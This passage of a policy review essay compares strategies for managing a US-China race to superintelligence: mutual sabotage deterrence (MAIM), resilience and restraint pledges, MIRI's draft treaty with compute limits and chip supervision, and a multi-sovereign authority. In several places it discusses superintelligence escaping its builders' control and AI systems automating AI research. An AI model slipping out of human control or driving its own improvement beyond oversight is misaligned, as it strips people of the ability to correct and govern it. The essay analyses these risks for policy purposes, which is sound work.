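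Other RAND researchers have since made similar arguments. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should make its AI sector more resilient and prepare to counter whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries field, rather than try to win the race or slow it. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a competitive national AI strategy.

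### Why gradual progress matters

Mazarr's strategy depends on superintelligence arriving unevenly and in a thousand small steps rather than a few large, recognisable ones. He expects AI to far surpass people in some fields but to be less useful in others, such as biology and strategic decision-making, where he thinks causes interact in too many ways for greater intelligence to bring proportionate gains. Many breakthroughs would take years to matter because someone would still have to validate the discovery or manufacture the product. If he is right, no government will see its rival suddenly become able to take over, so none will have an obvious moment to strike.

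The dangers he expects instead are separate and cumulative: a small group that designs a pathogen, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, an AI system that slips out of control. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, so destroying a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them. Game theory offers some support. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends his model of the race to include accumulating risks such as misuse and misalignment, and finds that these risks could create conditions for the rivals to cooperate on non-proliferation.

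The political scientist James Fearon gives a separate reason to doubt sudden dominance in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its weapons in a single operation that nobody can test in advance. The defender can cut its command systems off from outside networks, use decoys, and make some choices at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon's argument doesn't depend on slow AI progress, so it supports Mazarr's conclusion even if Mazarr's forecast is wrong.

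Slow progress may also be risky, however. Two other contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's capabilities, and that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it leads developers to cut corners on safety and security. If Kreps is right, the gradual path that Mazarr finds reassuring would give governments more time to misjudge each other.

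### Opposite advice about hardening

Under MAIM, the powers would leave their AI facilities exposed. Mazarr instead proposes Resilient Equilibrium, in which they would protect those facilities so that neither could gain by attacking. Both approaches use deterrence by denial, but MAIM lowers the chance that a bid for dominance will succeed, while Resilient Equilibrium lowers the chance that sabotage will.

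Hardening a project lengthens the time a rival needs to disable it. Under Barnett and Scher's condition for a stable sabotage regime, MAIM fails once the rival can no longer count on stopping the project before breakout. Mazarr sees the same change as an improvement, because he thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, the nuclear peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, and MAIM would make the threat of a first strike permanent. He wants each power to be able to retaliate by many different means after any attack on its AI.

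A state can retaliate only if it knows who attacked it. Karl Mueller, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, observes that a large missile strike would be obvious, but a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay hidden. Resilient Equilibrium therefore has to rely mostly on hardening and spare capacity against covert attacks.

A power also can't safely assume that its rival has chosen the same policy. Suppose the United States hardens its data centres in good faith while Beijing thinks in MAIM's terms. Beijing would expect to lose its means of stopping an American bid for superintelligence, and might decide to act before the work was finished. An American pledge not to attack Chinese projects would not ease that fear, because Beijing would be worried about what the United States might do with superintelligence once it had it.

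In Delaney's description, the recommended form of MAIM has the United States and China raise their AI capabilities slowly together, under a continuing threat of sabotage. Mazarr also wants the two countries to stay roughly level, but he proposes nothing that would force whichever is ahead to wait for the other.

### Making a promise of restraint believable

A leading state would therefore also need to promise not to use superintelligence to threaten its rivals' survival. Hendrycks and Khoja think rivals could not trust such a promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could make it more believable.

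The model is a game between a leader and a rival. The leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. It sends a signal of restraint, which lowers its score by *m*. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war, in which each side loses *c*. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader obtains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it. An aggressive leader gains *V_D* from dominating its rival, and a restrained one gains nothing. In either case, the dominated rival loses *V_B*, which is greater than *c*. If the leader holds back, both score zero, apart from any loss from the signal.

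An aggressive leader, like a restrained one, wants to avoid a war before it has its advantage, so both send the same signal, and in the basic game the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions. A signal can still work by changing what the leader wants to do later. If the leader would lose at least as much by breaking its promise as it would gain from domination (*m* ≥ *V_D*), even an aggressive leader holds back, and the rival has no reason to attack. This works only if the leader's eventual loss depends on whether it keeps its promise.

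| Mechanism | Example | Does keeping the promise save the leader money or harm? | Patell and Guest's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public vow to respect other states' sovereignty | Yes; only a leader that breaks its word loses reputation | Probably too weak alone |
| Sunk costs | Spending now on research to make AI models follow their rules | No; the money has gone either way | Poorly suited |
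| Instalment costs | Years of upkeep for a military base that defends an ally | No; the bills arrive either way | Same weakness as sunk costs |
| Reducible costs | AI chips kept in another country, which can seize them | Yes; the leader keeps the use of its chips | Among the more promising, but largely untried |

The military base is an example of showing resolve to fight, but a restrained government and an aggressive one would both pay for it, and building it would not reduce either one's reason to dominate its rival.

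Even the two mechanisms that change the leader's incentives face what Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. The penalty has to outweigh the gains from a decisive strategic advantage, which could be enormous. A sum that looks huge today may look trivial to a country whose economy AI has transformed. A *type shift problem* also arises because a restrained government can lose office or change its mind as dominance comes within reach. In the model, the rival attacks if the probability of such a change exceeds *c*/*V_B*. If domination would be ten times as bad for the rival as a preventive war, a probability above 10 percent is enough. Under the game's payoffs, though, a type shift matters only when the penalty is too small to deter an aggressive government.

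The same threshold shows why Patell and Guest are more hopeful about realistic conditions. A rival doesn't know whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it. Suppose Beijing puts these chances at 50, 50 and 60 percent, with each estimate assuming the previous condition is met. The overall risk is 15 percent, above the 10 percent threshold. If American measures cut the last figure to 30 percent, the risk falls to 7.5 percent and war no longer looks worthwhile. A penalty too small to stop the most aggressive government could still lower the risk enough if it would stop a moderately tempted one.

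Patell and Guest suggest combining several modest measures in the near term. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Congress could require consultation before any first strike and tighten its oversight of covert action. The Pentagon could allow more scrutiny of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, although rivals might take new rules as a sign that such weapons are coming.

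A *foreclosure guarantee* would go further and make domination impossible, for example with AI systems that always refuse to help design overwhelming weapons. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals that reliable. Rivals would also have to verify that there was no secret system without the restriction, and that the AI wouldn't help build a successor without it.

Patell and Guest's plan for holding chips abroad shows how much a serious guarantee might require. The United States would keep many chips in a country over which it had little control, and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that Washington would accept such an arrangement today. The plan would also deliberately leave valuable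 AI infrastructure exposed, which is closer to MAIM's approach than to Mazarr's.

### An agreement before deployment

An older proposal calls for the powers to negotiate while each still has leverage. Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will probably be able to deploy a dominant AI system within two years. It could accept this, threaten the rival, or seek an agreement on when and how the rival will use the system. Great powers seldom accept such a prospect calmly, although the United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s. Threats might escalate into war, so an agreement before deployment may be the least bad choice.

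The agreement would have two main clauses. The first would bar anyone from deploying the system until its developers could prove that it was aligned, meaning that it would pursue the goals people intended. The second would specify those goals. The parties could accept medical research and clean energy fairly easily, but not the promotion of one state's ideology. Fundamental physics would be harder to judge, because it might lead to a new energy source or a new weapon.

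The developing state could show that it was keeping the agreement by announcing large training runs in advance or letting rivals examine its training data. It could also install locks that required two governments' permission before certain computations could start. The United States and its rivals might also run a single project together, as several countries do with the International Space Station.

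The proposal would need more institutions and procedures than Mazarr's pledge, and two years is a short time given that START took nine. It also assumes that governments know how far their rivals have progressed, and it may need to be backed by careful threats to get a reluctant leader to negotiate. But waiting is also risky. In one scenario in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, nobody makes a deal early, one major power eventually pulls ahead, and by then the others have nothing to bargain with.

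### If progress is sudden

Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could make one side fear strategic defeat. He expects leaders to see that progress is gradual, and in early 2026 he found little sign that either government thought otherwise. He says Chinese experts cared as much about applying and spreading AI as about having the best model. But small steps can follow one another quickly. If a country leads by six months and its progress then becomes ten times faster, those six months bring as much progress as five years did before. Mazarr does not consider the possibility that fully automated AI research could cause such an acceleration.

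Hardening would then mainly help the leader. Its rival could not stop the project, and any further investment the rival made might come too late. The rival would still have nuclear weapons, which would protect it from conquest if Fearon is right. Mueller answers that governments act on what they believe, so a state that expected to lose its deterrent might attack even if it was mistaken.

A promise made before a state leaps to a decisive strategic advantage would do little to restrain it afterwards. States that break their word usually suffer because others refuse to deal with them, but Patell and Guest point out that a state with such an advantage might no longer need the others. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Some restraint could remain, since leaders may prefer prosperity and respect to ruling the world by force.

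The promise may also only need to last until rivals catch up in AI or gain some other strength. Pledges are therefore more useful when a lead is likely to be temporary, and much less useful if automated research keeps widening it.

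## The case that only a comprehensive treaty would hold

MAIM and Resilient Equilibrium both leave states free to try to build superintelligence. MAIM makes the attempt risky, while under Resilient Equilibrium states promise not to attack it. MIRI's researchers think that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would escape its builders' control, whichever state built it. These researchers want every country to stop trying to build one, under rules that other countries can check and enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of MIRI's draft treaty and gives reasons for each article.

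### What a balance between rivals leaves out

Some people who doubt that a treaty would last share the worry behind it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing for superintelligence exposes the United States to three risks. The country could lose the race, or it could provoke a war, because rivals may fear being overtaken and because AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides may expect to win. Humans could also lose control of the AI that wins the race.

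Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either power attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless research programme. They think this could change if one side saw that the other's AI was improving itself very quickly. They also doubt that China is racing yet, and warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

Developers in a race are tempted to skip safety work, and even if most are careful, the least careful one may decide the outcome. If ten projects each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 40 percent.

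Deterrence between states mainly addresses the risk of losing the race, and even a perfect balance would not stop either power from losing control of its own AI. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of losing control as medium under mutual sabotage and low under a worldwide halt, though these are their own judgements and both favour a halt.

Resilience has a different weakness. Scher and colleagues expect AI to make some attacks much cheaper than the defences against them, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence could win in the end, as with critical computer networks, they expect a period when attackers can already use AI but defenders have not yet used it to secure everything.

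The strength of the case for a comprehensive treaty depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance would be unacceptable. But the survey records opinions about something nobody has observed, and judging a treaty also requires knowing how much it would lower the risk.

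### Limits on training and research

Article I forbids the parties to develop or deploy superintelligence, or to let anyone under their jurisdiction do so. They would also have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to stop outsiders. This goes further than the NPT, in which the nuclear states promise not to help others get the bomb. The NPT has survived several countries building nuclear weapons outside it, but Scher and colleagues think that one superintelligence anywhere would endanger everyone.

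A ban on superintelligence would be hard to apply by itself, because developers can't reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Article IV therefore limits training compute.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP, about a week's work for 16 H100 chips | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs the consent of American and Chinese inspectors on site |
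| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions such as some medical or self-driving systems |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts below the training compute of some models that were already public in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using such models but could not retrain them heavily. A numerical limit is also harder to dispute than MAIM's main red line, fully automated AI research, because two governments may disagree about when research has reached that point.

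In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty with a global cap on compute as its main provision. A fixed cap becomes less effective over time because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling, by about a factor of three a year according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen H100s, which nobody would have to register, could then train it in a week instead of two years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved about two years' worth of compute by itself.

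Article VIII therefore restricts research on more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains unrestricted. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. They cite precedents such as the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work starting in 1994.

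Better algorithms could also undermine MAIM by making large data centres unnecessary. Apart from the red line on fully automated research, its proposed understandings do not restrict the work that could produce such algorithms.

### Chips under supervision

Supervision would apply to clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 compares to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Under Article V, each party would have 120 days to find all larger clusters on its territory, register them and place them in declared facilities. It would then update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Smaller registered clusters might have to move to shared sites, which their owners would use remotely.

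Scher and colleagues reject registering only new chips, although this would be much easier and new chips would soon outnumber the old ones. They argue that the danger depends on how many unsupervised chips exist, whatever their share of the total, because a secret project needs only enough of them to train one dangerous system.

Article VI provides for tracking new chips from the factory to the data centre. It also allows a cap on yearly production, so that no party can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Under Article VII, inspectors and instruments would check what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any chips that nobody could check. It is uncertain how soon such checks would detect cheating, but in a minimal regime each power has to learn all this by spying.

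Registered clusters are also easier to disable, which is the aim of MAIM's understanding against hardening too. A stricter treaty could require states to destroy the chips and close the factories, so that breakout might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose supervision to preserve the use of existing AI, and accept a shorter warning.

### Who decides and who enforces

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would set policy by consensus. A technical body under a director-general would track chips and review training runs. In an emergency the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. Each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions. The technical body would also pass everything it learned to both governments, because Scher and colleagues expect each to insist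 on reaching its own conclusions.

A party that suspected a hidden site could ask for a challenge inspection. If the Council agreed, the host would have to give access within 24 hours. But because the Council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. The consensus rule may make the agreement easier for both powers to accept, but it weakens inspections between the two countries that matter most. Each would have to rely on its own intelligence and on whistleblowers, to whom the agreement offers asylum.

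The agreement also has an escalation ladder. Under Article XII, a party with credible evidence of forbidden work would normally begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those failed, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop. The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action. Scher and colleagues spell out the threat because they consider deterrence central to the agreement.

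A comprehensive treaty of this kind therefore contains much of MAIM. It adds published limits on when force is permissible and a review by the Council after any use of force, which should make misunderstandings less likely. These additions do less to make the threat believable, since a great power whose data centre had just been bombed might ignore its promise not to retaliate.

The treaty also covers third countries, which a balance between two powers does not. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Countries that refused to join would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, while members could keep using chips under supervision. Non-members would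 also be subject to Article XII. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered clusters. North Korea's departure from the NPT shows why such a rule might be necessary and how hard it would be to enforce.

### Why sabotage could only be a stage

Barnett and Scher think rivals could probably see and sabotage each other's AI projects in 2025, when training a leading model took many thousands of chips. But they think this could change, which would make mutual sabotage unstable. Sabotage also slows AI development without any agreed test for when it would be safe to continue.

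Waiting could also make the agreement harder to verify. It mainly restricts training, on the assumption that the models already in use are safe enough to run. Once a model can do much of the work of AI research, inspectors also have to check what its copies are doing, which is harder. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that models had not obviously reached that point. A year later, Rendall and colleagues described AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. The agreement as drafted may therefore already permit more than intended.

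Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt the whole text at once. They describe six stages:

1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, including a pledge not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Each country starts tracking its chips.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance.
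3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking them.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe, and governments prepare for its effects on society.
6. The world builds superintelligence, using the solutions they have found.

The first two stages would amount to a minimal regime, with pledges, something like a hotline, and no standing body. MIRI and the supporters of minimal regimes could agree on these steps but disagree about whether it is safe to stop there. Scher and colleagues call the sequence one possible path and admit that, in mid-2025, neither government was worried enough to accept a halt.

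### A central authority that many states could stop

An intermediate design, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, extends MAIM with a strong international organisation. It would hold most of the world's frontier compute in a few secure facilities, where AI development would continue up to agreed limits. The organisation could stop dangerous work by cutting off access to its chips and models. Every member state could also stop such work, through collective off-switches or, in extreme cases, by intervening alone.

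One argument for this design is that AI development may soon become too dispersed for ordinary inspections. More efficient training and better methods of refining and using trained models each bring roughly a threefold gain a year, so the same chips could yield about ten times as much AI capability each year. A country could also cheat in secret, as the Soviet Union did after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. It ran a weapons programme of about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence badly underestimated the programme's size until defectors revealed it. Concentrating the chips would make a secret AI programme easier to detect.

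The other part concerns what states do with AI they already have. Two countries with equally good AI would still have reason to automate their industries and armed forces as fast as possible, even at the expense of democratic control at home. If both depended on the same facilities, they could slow down together.

Giving many states the power to intervene guards against tyranny by the organisation. It also gives middle powers a role, since France, Britain and the EU could form an early coalition and announce what would make them intervene. However, these countries may be unable to threaten an American or Chinese project credibly, and a mistaken or self-interested shutdown becomes more likely as more states gain the power to shut down a facility. The design also lets frontier development continue, so an error inside a central facility could still cause the loss of control that MIRI's agreement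 is meant to prevent.

### The price of a halt

MIRI's agreement would be intrusive. Foreign inspectors would examine the code and data behind medium-sized training runs, and officials would question scientists about their work. The rules would also cover military and intelligence data centres. The agreement allows less invasive checks at sensitive sites and bars inspectors from taking data out of training facilities, but Scher and colleagues accept that secrets might still leak.

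The treaty would also concentrate power. The Executive Council could amend the entire agreement without any other party's consent, so most countries would accept limits on their computers and scientists that Washington and Beijing could rewrite. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous for freedom, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave it in the hands of between one and ten people. That reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but it does much less to justify the treaty's surveillance if superintelligence is a long way off. Barnett and Scher assign a medium risk of the world getting stuck with a bad regime to both a halt and mutual sabotage, so even by their estimate the treaty has no clear advantage over MAIM on this risk.

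A halt would also deprive people of some benefits of AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it would hurt industry and financial markets and give up the American lead. Existing models would stay in use, and narrow systems for medicine or industry could improve. But general-purpose models would stop advancing, perhaps for decades, and science would lose any help that better ones might have given.

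Some AI companies hope to shorten the wait by having AI do the safety research. Scher and colleagues fear that early systems will be too weak to solve the problem quickly and that stronger ones will be too dangerous to rely on. They grant that a pause of around five years might lower the risk substantially, but want an agreement that can last longer in case the problem proves harder.

### How a halt could end

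The agreement has no expiry date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have had years of success in solving alignment problems and experts agree that the methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under worldwide monitoring. Barnett and Scher list "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt. The halt might also fail before the conditions for lifting it are met. Leaders who suspected a covert project elsewhere might have to choose between trusting the agreement and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

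Rendall and colleagues doubt that a halt could last even if states accepted the monitoring, because better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They put more hope in safety research, which countries could do together or alone. A country that found a solution would have good reason to give it away, since no state gains if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. Similarly, the United States told the Soviet Union during the Cold War about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

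Sharing research in this way would fit easily into a minimal regime. But it works only if researchers find a solution before somebody builds a superintelligence, and even a temporary halt would give them more time.

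## Would threats of sabotage deter a great power?

MAIM can do without most treaties only if the threat of sabotage deters governments from bidding for dominance. In the spring of 2025, soon after *Superintelligence Strategy* appeared, critics began to dispute that it would, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered them that September.

David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (MIRI, 2025) judges MAIM by seven conditions for successful deterrence. A state must be unable to do what is forbidden without crossing the red line. Its rival must have made clear where the line is, be able to see when it is crossed, and have both the means and the will to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state would gain by crossing the line, and the state must care about both. The paper finds MAIM weak on the red line, the credibility of the threat, and the balance of harm and gain.

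Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. They think AI lacks four things that make nuclear threats effective: an unmistakable red line, a clear view of an approaching attack, certainty about who launched it, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are less sure whether a state could still strike back, whether its strike would succeed, and whether humans would keep control of the technology.

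### Hundreds of targets in a nuclear-armed state

The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr made the most practical objection to threats of sabotage in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). As Mazarr later summarised it, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If a government could stop a rival's AI only by starting a nuclear war, it would have trouble convincing anyone that it would carry out the threat.

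Abecassis doubts that lesser attacks would achieve much. Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises about AI rivalry, he has often seen the American and Chinese teams sabotage each other's projects and both continue at a slower pace. He has not yet seen sabotage, or even open attack, halt AI development in a game, though he admits the sample is small.

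Wildeford and Delaney add that the target of sabotage can deter it with threats of its own. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Beijing would therefore have to consider the risk of nuclear war well before it escalated to the most severe forms of sabotage, and it might decide that American dominance was the smaller risk.

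Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states have the means to sabotage a rival's AI projects, because the largest AI facilities are exposed and security is lax at most AI companies. They also expect states to become more willing to do so as norms change. Mutual assured destruction, they say, would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930, and officials will have little trouble justifying sabotage once they understand what a rival could do with superintelligence. Rehman and his colleagues had called the threat "unilateral and coercive", but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage would be self-defence.

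The number of sites an attacker has to hit depends on its goal. Crippling a country's whole AI industry might require hitting hundreds of sites, but delaying one project requires hitting only the sites that project depends on. Suppose each attack on a site succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. An attacker that has to disable every site would succeed about half the time against three sites, but only about 1 percent of the time against 20. MAIM's threat is therefore fairly believable against a project concentrated at a few sites, and much less so against one spread across many.

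The prediction about norms has some support. India struck bases inside nuclear-armed Pakistan in 2025 without starting a nuclear war. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, so such buildings are no longer off limits in wartime. But Iran was already in a conflict with the United States, and neither host country has nuclear weapons. The RAND objection still seems right that a missile attack on an American or Chinese data centre in peacetime would be a much bigger step. Covert interference is a more credible threat, but it may also be less effective.

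### Whether sabotage costs more than stopping

Even a believable threat may not deter a state that has little to lose by ignoring it. According to Rehman and his colleagues, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, the loss from halting AI development would be "essentially the same" as the loss from an attack, since either way the state loses its programme. It might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before the attack could then prevent it, so the threat may even encourage the state to move faster.

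Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even if a state is determined to race, threats of sabotage could still push it towards safer methods and slow it down by forcing it to spend resources on protection. They doubt that any state would in practice press on regardless of the consequences once it expected sabotage.

The objection depends on how much a state would have to give up to be left alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values its AI industry at 100 and world dominance at 1,000. As in the earlier example, an undisturbed bid for dominance would succeed 60 percent of the time and rivals stop nine bids out of ten, so a bid has a 6 percent chance of success, worth 60. If each sabotaged bid destroys 80 of the industry's value, the average loss is 72. The bid then has an expected net loss of 12, so the government does better to stay behind the red line if that lets it keep its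 industry.

If rivals insisted that the government dismantle the industry, it would lose 100 by stopping, and making the bid would be the better choice. Rehman and his colleagues are therefore right about a demand for a complete halt, but their argument is weaker when applied to a narrow red line. Even a narrow line may fail to deter a government that values dominance more. If it values dominance at 2,000 instead of 1,000, the same bid gains 48.

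These numbers also depend on sabotage ending a bid, but Abecassis expects it only to delay one. He thinks a delay would not deter a state that believed its survival or world dominance was at stake. Yet a delay may still give the rival time to catch up. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in 2025, so six months of disruption to the American side alone could have closed the gap. If each country delayed the other equally, the gap would remain, although both would reach dangerous systems later.

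A state can also close the gap by stealing its rival's model weights. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently one of MAIM's authors, wrote that such theft is arguably a form of sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. Delaney points out that China has fewer chips and might not keep up even with the same models.

The threats most likely to deter a great power are probably also the most dangerous. Abecassis argues that to deter a highly motivated state, rivals would probably have to threaten things other than its AI project. That would change MAIM from deterrence by denial into deterrence by punishment, with a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for such threats when they write that, if a state hardens its project and refuses to negotiate, others could "justifiably consider sober next steps". They do not say what those steps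 would be.

Leaders may not calculate this way. Abecassis thinks a cautious government might give up a bid that looked good on average if it would probably lose a huge investment. But he notes that private companies do most AI development, so a government can join a race without deciding to, simply by leaving its companies alone for fear that interfering would mean losing the lead.

### Untraceable attacks and the fear of retaliation

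A nuclear attacker knows that its victim will identify it and strike back with the weapons that survive. According to Wildeford and Delaney, neither is assured with AI. An attacker could use AI to imitate another country's methods, and nobody knows how well a state's ability to respond would survive an AI-enabled attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the prospect of failure deters a state no matter who would cause the failure. This is right about deterrence by denial. Difficult attribution may even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur that expects to escape blame has less reason to fear retaliation.

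But attribution matters for another part of their argument, in which actions on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder are meant to show a state that it has crossed a line. If the state can't tell whether a rival or an ordinary fault made its project fail, it learns nothing about anyone's red lines, so a saboteur can't stay hidden and also send that warning. If the state blames the wrong country, it may retaliate against a government that did nothing. Delaney suggests that Russia might have more reason than China to sabotage American projects, because Russia can't otherwise compete in AI, so an American president could face at least two plausible suspects.

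MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, but fear of it could deter a would-be saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for any sabotage, harden its facilities and conceal how far its projects had advanced. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than a MAIM balance without close coordination on red lines. Hendrycks and Khoja would see such hardening as evidence of hostile intent. Nobody can know in advance which government would back down, and both would have reason to exaggerate their resolve.

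### Is full automation a visible line?

Red lines are subject to what Wildeford and Delaney call the "salami slicing problem", in which a state moves towards superintelligence in steps so small that none seems to justify an attack. Abecassis adds that AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trains a model to be better at programming will probably also make it better at AI research, even unintentionally. Developers can also extend a model's abilities considerably after training it.

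MAIM's main red line, fully automated AI research, may also come too late, since rivals would have no time to act if such research led to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that better transparency would let states enforce earlier red lines. Abecassis objects that this is circular, because rivals are supposed to win transparency by threatening sabotage but need transparency to tell when a threat is justified. *Superintelligence Strategy* assumes that espionage would be enough at first, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than that paper acknowledges.

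Hendrycks and Khoja reply more broadly that deterrence can work even when red lines are vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead those countries to shoot down a plane, but it would probably be bolder if it knew they never would.

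These comparisons are limited because both sides can recognise a national blackout or an aircraft crossing a border, even if they disagree about how serious it is, whereas no such event marks the automation of research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and, according to Help Net Security, had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

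By both companies' accounts, AI research was not fully automated in the autumn of 2026. But when a share climbs from 1 percent to 26 percent in half a year, a rival has no obvious point at which to act, and the two companies don't measure the same thing. The word "fully" also leaves a large loophole, because a developer could keep a few people to approve whatever its systems proposed and truthfully deny that its research was fully automated. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Beijing could take that as an admission that American companies were crossing the line, while Washington could point to the human supervisors.

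Full automation therefore reasonably describes what MAIM's supporters fear, and it identifies extreme cases well enough. However, a government can't use it to decide when to begin escalating. Published figures like Anthropic's might help if rivals could check them and agreed on what to count, but that would require more cooperation than the minimal form of MAIM provides.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of compute, which outsiders can monitor more easily. A clear line this far from the danger is easier to apply than a vague one close to it, but it does much less to justify an attack. Large data centres are also ordinary investments, so few governments would believe that a rival would risk war over one unless both had first agreed to forbid it, which would amount to something close to a treaty.

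### From three probabilities to one

Delaney tries to put a number on the whole chain of events. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the potential saboteur, and estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. China watches American AI closely, he argues, but many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If China does expect disempowerment, he gives a 60 percent chance that it acts. The strategic logic seems strong to him, but leaders may find it psychologically and institutionally hard to begin. If China acts, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. The calculation is

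*0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.252,*

or about a 25 percent chance that the dynamic slows AI development by at least six months.

| Assumption | China expects disempowerment | China then acts | The US then yields | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney's estimate | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |
| Every input ten points higher | 80% | 70% | 70% | 39% |
| Every input ten points lower | 60% | 50% | 50% | 15% |
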